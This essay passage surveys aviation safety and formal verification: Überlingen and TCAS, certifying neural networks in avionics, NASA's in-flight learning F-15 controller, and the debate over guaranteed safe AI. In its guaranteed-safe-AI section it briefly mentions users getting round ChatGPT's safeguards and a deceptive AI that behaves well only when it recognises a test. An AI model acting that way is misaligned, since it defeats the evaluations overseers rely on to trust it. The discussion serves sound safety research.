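Schumann's main example was a failure involving the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns airline pilots when another aircraft is less than a minute from hitting them. The units on the two aircraft coordinate by radio so that one crew is ordered to climb and the other to descend. Nancy Leveson, Mats Heimdahl and others had written formal specifications of TCAS and analysed them in detail.

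On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 freighter flying from Bergamo to Brussels approached each other at right angles and at the same height, near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had working TCAS units. They collided, killing all 69 people on the Tupolev and both pilots of the Boeing, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*. The flight recorders and the controller's tapes, which Learmount described for FlightGlobal, show how it happened:

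| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 43 | The Swiss controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they soon begin to |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obey |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend, and the Tupolev's crew continue down |
| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

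If both crews had followed TCAS, or if both had ignored it, the aircraft would probably have missed each other. The Tupolev's crew had to choose between opposite instructions from the controller and TCAS. The controller was working alone while a colleague rested, and did not know what instructions TCAS had given.

Schumann counted the pilots, the airline and air traffic control as parts of the system that had failed. He said the airline had "supposedly" told its pilots to ignore warnings and fly the most profitable route. The official findings do not seem to support this. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the investigators criticised Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, for its controller training and safety management. They also found that international rules on how pilots should respond to TCAS were ambiguous,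 so regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently. The rules now give TCAS priority over the controller, according to Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*. A later version of TCAS is better at reversing its orders when one crew does not follow them.

A successor, ACAS X, chooses its advice from large tables that engineers compute in advance. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Johns Hopkins used a theorem prover to establish which advice is safe in which situations. They compared the results with a development version of ACAS X and found cases where its advice did not meet their safety conditions, which engineers could then examine before the system entered service. But the proof assumes that the pilot follows the advice within a set time, which the Tupolev's crew did not do.

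### Telling people what is wrong

Schumann called modelling and predicting human behaviour "still a big unsolved issue" when people share control with a machine. He thought a fully automated aircraft might have coped at Überlingen, but people and machines would still share the same roads and skies, and each could surprise the other. He added that attackers could exploit systems meant to make travel safer, such as ADS-B, which aircraft use to broadcast their positions without encryption.

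People may also refuse to use automated vehicles. Schumann had heard that passengers rejected driverless trains on BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail network, and that BART had to put drivers back. In fact, BART's trains ran automatically but carried operators from the time the network opened in 1972.

Another of his examples shows how hard it is to keep operators informed. On 4 November 2010 an engine burst on a Qantas Airbus A380 as it climbed out of Singapore, and the debris damaged the aircraft's structure and many of its systems. The crew dealt with what the ATSB's *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013) calls a "multitude of system failures" and landed safely. (The ATSB is Australia's transport safety investigator.)

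Schumann said that the pilots received around 400 messages, some of them contradictory or dangerous to act on. That number looks too high, since David Evans, a senior Qantas captain who was in the cockpit, recalled 43 in the first minute and about ten more after that. The crew still needed about 50 minutes to work through the procedures. Schumann also joked about engines that would not shut down, but only one kept running, because debris had damaged its control wiring. Firefighters eventually drowned it with water and foam.

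Each of the A380's warnings might have been correct by its own specification, but the crew needed a short, consistent account of what still worked, and that requirement is difficult to state as a formula. Schumann raised the same difficulty for cars with driver assistance, which must correct a driver's mistake without frightening the driver into making another.

### The laws of robotics

Muehlhauser's "Asimovian" properties came from *The First Law of Robotics*, a 1994 paper by Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington. Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a person or, through inaction, let a person come to harm. Weld and Etzioni asked how a machine could follow such a law when nobody had defined "harm" precisely. They worked with software agents that plan sequences of actions on a computer. An agent told to free disk space might delete files its owner needs.

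Weld and Etzioni proposed two kinds of constraint. The first, "dont-disturb", forbids the agent from changing a given condition, for example by deleting a file that has no backup. The second, "restore", lets the agent change a condition if it changes it back by the end. The planner checks its steps against these constraints and looks for another plan if a step would break one. Somebody must still list the conditions worth protecting, and the planner needs correct information about what its actions will do. Weld and Etzioni presented the work as a call to arms and left much of the problem open, including when an agent should stop people from harming themselves.

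Schumann thought formal methods were strong enough to specify and verify complex systems. But he told MIRI that engineers would have to solve many problems, including recovery from human mistakes and equipment failures, before they came close to discussing anything as global as the laws of robotics. In another interview, Gerwin Klein, who led the verification of seL4, told Muehlhauser that the robots in Asimov's stories often do surprising things that are perfectly valid under the laws.

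## Learning systems and what follows for advanced AI

The views on software that learns in this section come from papers Schumann wrote with colleagues at NASA and the Technical University of Munich, mostly between 2005 and 2024, rather than from the MIRI interview. Every paper has several authors, so some of these views may not be Schumann's own.

### Why neural networks fit DO-178 badly

If an engineer writes an ordinary program to stop an aircraft at a red runway sign, a reviewer can find the line that tests for red and trace it back to a requirement. A neural network has no such line. In each layer, its code multiplies the inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function. A training algorithm sets the weights from examples. Depending on the weights, much the same code can read signs or recommend a cruising altitude.

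Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, consider it practically impossible to match a network's individual weights to the functions they serve, so DO-178C's traceability objectives cannot be met. Meeting the coverage objectives is easy but shows very little, because the code has almost no decisions and a single random input can exercise all of it. The standard lets developers store settings in data files if they verify all the behaviour that results from the data, which is practical for a small configuration table but not for a large network.

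These problems arise even if the network stays fixed after training. Some networks keep learning in flight, so their weights change and the system in use is no longer the one engineers tested. The FAA calls networks that stay fixed "learned" AI and those that keep changing "learning" AI, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

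### The F-15 that learned in flight

Schumann's earlier work dealt with learning systems that change, which are the harder kind. NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project developed a learning controller for a modified F-15 fighter. Engineers could imitate damage using the aircraft's canards, which are extra movable surfaces in front of the wings.

In 2006 Gupta, Guenther and colleagues, including Schumann, described how the controller worked. It combined the pilot's commands with sensor readings to decide how fast the aircraft should roll, pitch and yaw. It then used a mathematical model of the aircraft to calculate how to move the control surfaces. If damage changed the aerodynamics, the model would be wrong and the aircraft would not move as intended. The neural network learned during flight to add a correction that reduced the difference between the intended and actual motion.

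A year earlier, Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues had explained in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* why such controllers are hard to certify. They accepted that a learning program is still deterministic, since it does the same thing whenever it starts from the same state and receives the same inputs. The difficulty is showing that it will learn the right thing, quickly enough and without losing control.

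Learning algorithms of this kind adjust the weights step by step to reduce an error. They can get stuck at a local minimum, where every small change makes the error worse although a better solution exists elsewhere. The result depends on the starting point, and a controller may have to restart in mid-flight. Learning can also go wrong when the aircraft is flying well, because the controller then hardly changes its commands. The algorithm receives mostly sensor noise and may wrongly learn that the controls have no effect.

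Speed and stability pull against each other. Suppose the correct value of a weight is zero, and each update subtracts K times its current value *x*:

new *x* = (1 − K) × *x*

If K is 0.1, the error takes 44 updates to fall below 1% of its original size. If K is 0.5, it takes seven. But if K is 2.5, each update overshoots and makes the error 50% larger, and the controller may make the aircraft move violently. A real network has many weights that affect one another, and nobody knows the correct values in advance. If the aircraft is damaged, the network may have only a few seconds to learn.

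Jacklin and colleagues proposed that engineers combine automatic analysis of the code, generation of parts of it with tools such as AutoFilter, and tests of the controller in increasingly realistic simulators. For some learning rules, engineers could also prove stability by showing that a quantity resembling the system's energy never increases. Such a proof shows that the error stays within some bound, but not how large the bound is or how long the error takes to reach it. Jacklin and colleagues also repeat a warning from Mats Heimdahl, who had helped analyse TCAS, that nobody knows how much more confidence several tools deserve than one.

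The group also wanted to watch the network as it learned, using a monitor called the Confidence Tool. The tool uses Bayesian statistics to estimate how probable different values of each weight are, given the data so far. From this it calculates a range around the network's output. A narrow range suggests the output is reliable, and a wide one could serve as a signal to start or stop learning.

Gupta and colleagues tried the tool in an F-15 simulator, at 20,000 feet and three-quarters of the speed of sound. When a canard failed and the pilot moved the controls, the range widened sharply, then narrowed as the network adapted. In further simulations, the network reduced the aircraft's lurch after some canard failures but made no difference to the smaller lurches after others. These results all come from simulators, so they are weak evidence of how well the tool would work in flight.

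The tool has a serious limitation, which Jacklin and colleagues acknowledge. It cannot distinguish a local solution from the best one, so it may report as much confidence for a network that has converged on a poor solution as for one that has found a good one. The standard for a good result was also partly subjective, because pilots traditionally rate an aircraft's handling on a ten-point scale.

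### Monitors with something to fall back on

A monitor is more useful if the aircraft has another controller to switch to. In the usual arrangement, a complex function such as a neural network issues commands while a simple monitor checks the aircraft against fixed limits. If the aircraft is about to exceed one, a switch hands control to a simpler backup that engineers have verified by ordinary means. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel note in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* that the standard ASTM F3269 covers such arrangements. Like Schumann's program generator, the network is then untrusted, so the monitor, the switch and the backup have to be correct.

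The monitor must switch to the backup before the aircraft reaches the limit. Suppose an aircraft must stay above 1,000 feet and is descending at 50 feet a second. If the switch takes one second and the backup then takes four seconds to level off, slowing the descent at a steady rate, the aircraft loses 150 feet. The monitor must therefore switch at 1,150 feet or higher. If the backup has never flown a damaged aircraft, the margin it needs may be unknown, and a very large margin would take control away from the network when nothing is wrong.

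A monitor also misses anything that nobody wrote a limit for, and it can fail if it depends on the same faulty sensor as the network. A good backup isn't always available either. NASA added a network to the F-15 because the conventional controller might not cope with damage, so handing a damaged aircraft back to that controller might not save it. Learning is most attractive in situations that engineers could not predict, where a verified backup is also hardest to provide.

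### Frozen networks in less critical uses

Schumann's later papers concern networks that stay fixed after training. Dmitriev and colleagues excluded learning in flight from their 2022 analysis because it adds "another layer of substantial complexity". They proposed treating the trained network as a set of low-level requirements, from which programmers write the code. Engineers still write ordinary requirements for what the network should achieve and test it against them. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements or structural coverage, so untraceable weights are allowed at that level. They concluded that a network can meet every level D objective under the existing standard.

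That seems right, but neural networks can pass level D only because it leaves out the objectives that they cannot satisfy.

The same three researchers then built a prototype that finds runway signs in camera images. They imagined three uses for the same network, with very different consequences if it failed:

| Use | What happens when the network finds a sign | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot's aid | The system reads the sign aloud | D |
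| Safety monitor | The system warns the crew of a "do not enter" sign, then brakes if they do not react | C |
| Autonomous taxiing | The aircraft steers by the sign | B or A |

In the second use, the network is the monitor, which reverses the arrangement described above. If the network fails to detect the sign, no other part of the system applies the brakes.

The researchers used 500 images from a flight simulator and about 50 real ones from cockpit videos on YouTube. They required a precision of 95%, and the network exceeded 99% on the combined test images. They meant this only as a demonstration, and it falls far short of the higher levels. By the rule of three, even a perfect score on 50 real images would be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 6%. The camera takes at least ten images a second, so with a sign always in view, an error rate of 1% would mean at least 360 mistakes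 an hour. Comparing successive images would probably remove many of these mistakes, but the prototype treats each image separately.

For levels A to C, Dmitriev and colleagues list several possible remedies that they were still evaluating. One is to run dissimilar systems side by side. If each of two systems fails once in 1,000 images and their failures are independent, both fail on the same image only once in a million. But the failures may not be independent, since fog might make both fail at once. Another remedy is to record the range of responses that the network's internal units give to normal images, and to raise an alarm if responses in operation fall outside that range.

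In 2024 Schumann and thirteen co-authors wrote a NASA memorandum on what evidence certification should require. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat et al., 2024) mainly covers static networks trained offline by supervised learning, which means learning from examples labelled with the correct answers. It recommends that developers specify the conditions in which the network will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, and check that the network still performs as required once it runs on the aircraft's hardware.

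Much of this evidence concerns the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's performance on its training data and its performance in use. Nobody can measure performance in use beforehand, so developers estimate it with test data that the network has not seen. The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the test data resemble real operation, and it may be wrong if the weather or time of day differs. According to the memorandum, measures such as average error also do not readily translate into safety objectives. The memorandum does not specify how much evidence is enough for a given level of criticality, so a developer could collect everything it recommends and still not know whether the FAA should approve the system.

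In a few cases engineers can check a network completely. The advice tables of the collision-avoidance system ACAS X are too large for current aircraft computers. Even a heavily reduced version of one table exceeds 2 gigabytes, while recent flight management computers have 512 megabytes of memory. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, trained small networks to imitate simplified versions of the tables. They compared each network with its table at every entry and stored the entries it got wrong. In operation, the system checks these exceptions first and uses the network only if it finds no match.

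The best networks reproduced at least 97% of the entries, and the stored exceptions corrected the rest. The combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones. The system matches the tables exactly, but only at the points they list, and it copies any bad advice they contain. The method also needs a complete table of correct answers, which nobody has for camera images.

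Christensen and colleagues report that earlier studies have shown machine learning to be compatible with conventional assurance up to level C for selected uses, including reading runway signs. They write that standard verification methods are insufficient above that level.

### The rules in 2026

Regulators have set much the same limits. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will initially accept only networks trained offline by supervised learning, and none at levels A or B. EASA is writing general rules first, and has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. A second proposal, due in 2026, would apply this framework to particular areas of aviation (Bailey 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). The agency was still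 moving towards such requirements in September 2026 (Ryan 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

The FAA works from individual projects, and it too is starting with networks that no longer learn. In one project, Collins Aerospace proposed a small network that recommends cruising altitudes. The function is level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, say that the FAA and the company agreed on evidence that could show compliance under existing rules.

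Two standards bodies, SAE and EUROCAE, are writing a joint standard known as ED-324 or ARP6983. Its first edition will cover only levels C and D. In August 2025 they were aiming to publish it in June 2026 (SAE and EUROCAE, 2025). In June 2026 it was still in development, with a new target of December, according to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026).

The FAA worries that the draft emphasises how developers build a network over how well the finished network works. Rushby had made a similar complaint about DO-178B, and Schumann's product-oriented certificates were one answer to it. But evidence about a finished neural network is harder to get than a proof that a program never accesses elements outside the bounds of its arrays.

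### Guaranteed safe AI

None of this work covers advanced general-purpose AI, so any lesson for it is an inference. The aviation researchers made progress by narrowing the problem. They froze the network, specified the conditions in which it would operate, and, for level D, kept a pilot in charge. An AI agent that takes on almost any task has no comparable list of operating conditions, even if its weights are frozen, and it may act faster than a person can check. Certifying the whole agent in this way looks unrealistic at present. Schumann's other approach, which leaves the complicated part untrusted and checks its output, seems more promising.

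*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes something similar for AI in general. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification, according to the world model. The certificate can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

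Dalrymple and colleagues mainly argue that testing cannot justify enough confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users found ways round its safeguards within a day of release. Testing also relies on later conditions resembling the test conditions, and powerful AI may itself change those later conditions. A deceptive system might recognise a test and behave well only then. Society already demands stronger evidence for aircraft and nuclear power plants, and Dalrymple and colleagues think AI developers should have to provide similar evidence once their systems are dangerous enough. They point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later cut the rate to below 0.4%.

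Schumann's interview and Butler and Finelli's calculations support them on testing. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design among its priorities, and lists turning what a network has learned into verified code as one method. It adds that this won't work for everything, since a physicist can usually program a method for steering a rocket but not the one they use to recognise their mother.

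Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, thinks such proposals promise too much. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he says he likes formal verification and wants it in a portfolio of methods. His first objection is that even a small modern model has billions of weights, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. The aviation evidence is consistent with this. Christensen and colleagues describe a tool, Reluplex, that proved ten properties of small collision-avoidance networks, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with network size.

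Schumann's factoring example gives a partial answer. A verifier doesn't have to understand the weights if it can check each proposed action before the AI carries it out. This works only if checking an action is much easier than choosing it, which is often true for a piece of code but may not be for a business plan or a new drug.

Hatfield-Dodds's second objection seems stronger. He argues that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody must still show that the model matches reality. His example is a proposal that DNA synthesis machines should prove their products safe for humans. Biologists do not understand human cells well enough to write the necessary model, and he estimates that getting there would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He would rather people worked directly on what could go wrong and why.

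Schumann's experience supports the critics on this point. The domain theory in his own system plays a role like that of a world model, and he found it a bottleneck even though its axioms covered little more than arithmetic, arrays and matrices. Describing people, cells or economies would take far more axioms, and no proof could show that those axioms are true.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate some of this. They allow several world models at once, with probabilities attached, and want models to overestimate the possible effects where feasible. The verifier would then fail to certify some safe actions. Overestimating also protects only against dangers the modellers have thought of, at least in outline.

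The third objection is to the hope that AI could write verified software for people to use in place of a powerful general AI. Hatfield-Dodds broadly likes such software but doubts that it can replace machine learning at what machine learning does best. He also thinks people would soon turn a harmless tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out its answers. AI has become much better at writing verified programs since his talk, which makes such software more practical. But this progress doesn't help with tasks such as vision, where nobody can write a complete specification, and it doesn't stop people from turning tools into agents.

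Safety therefore looks easiest to guarantee for narrow systems in well-understood surroundings, such as a program that must stay within its memory or a controller that must follow a known table. An AI agent working among people would need a world model that predicts how they respond to it, including when they misunderstand its advice or try to misuse it. Schumann told MIRI that predicting human behaviour was still unsolved even for pilots and drivers, whose tasks are far more limited.
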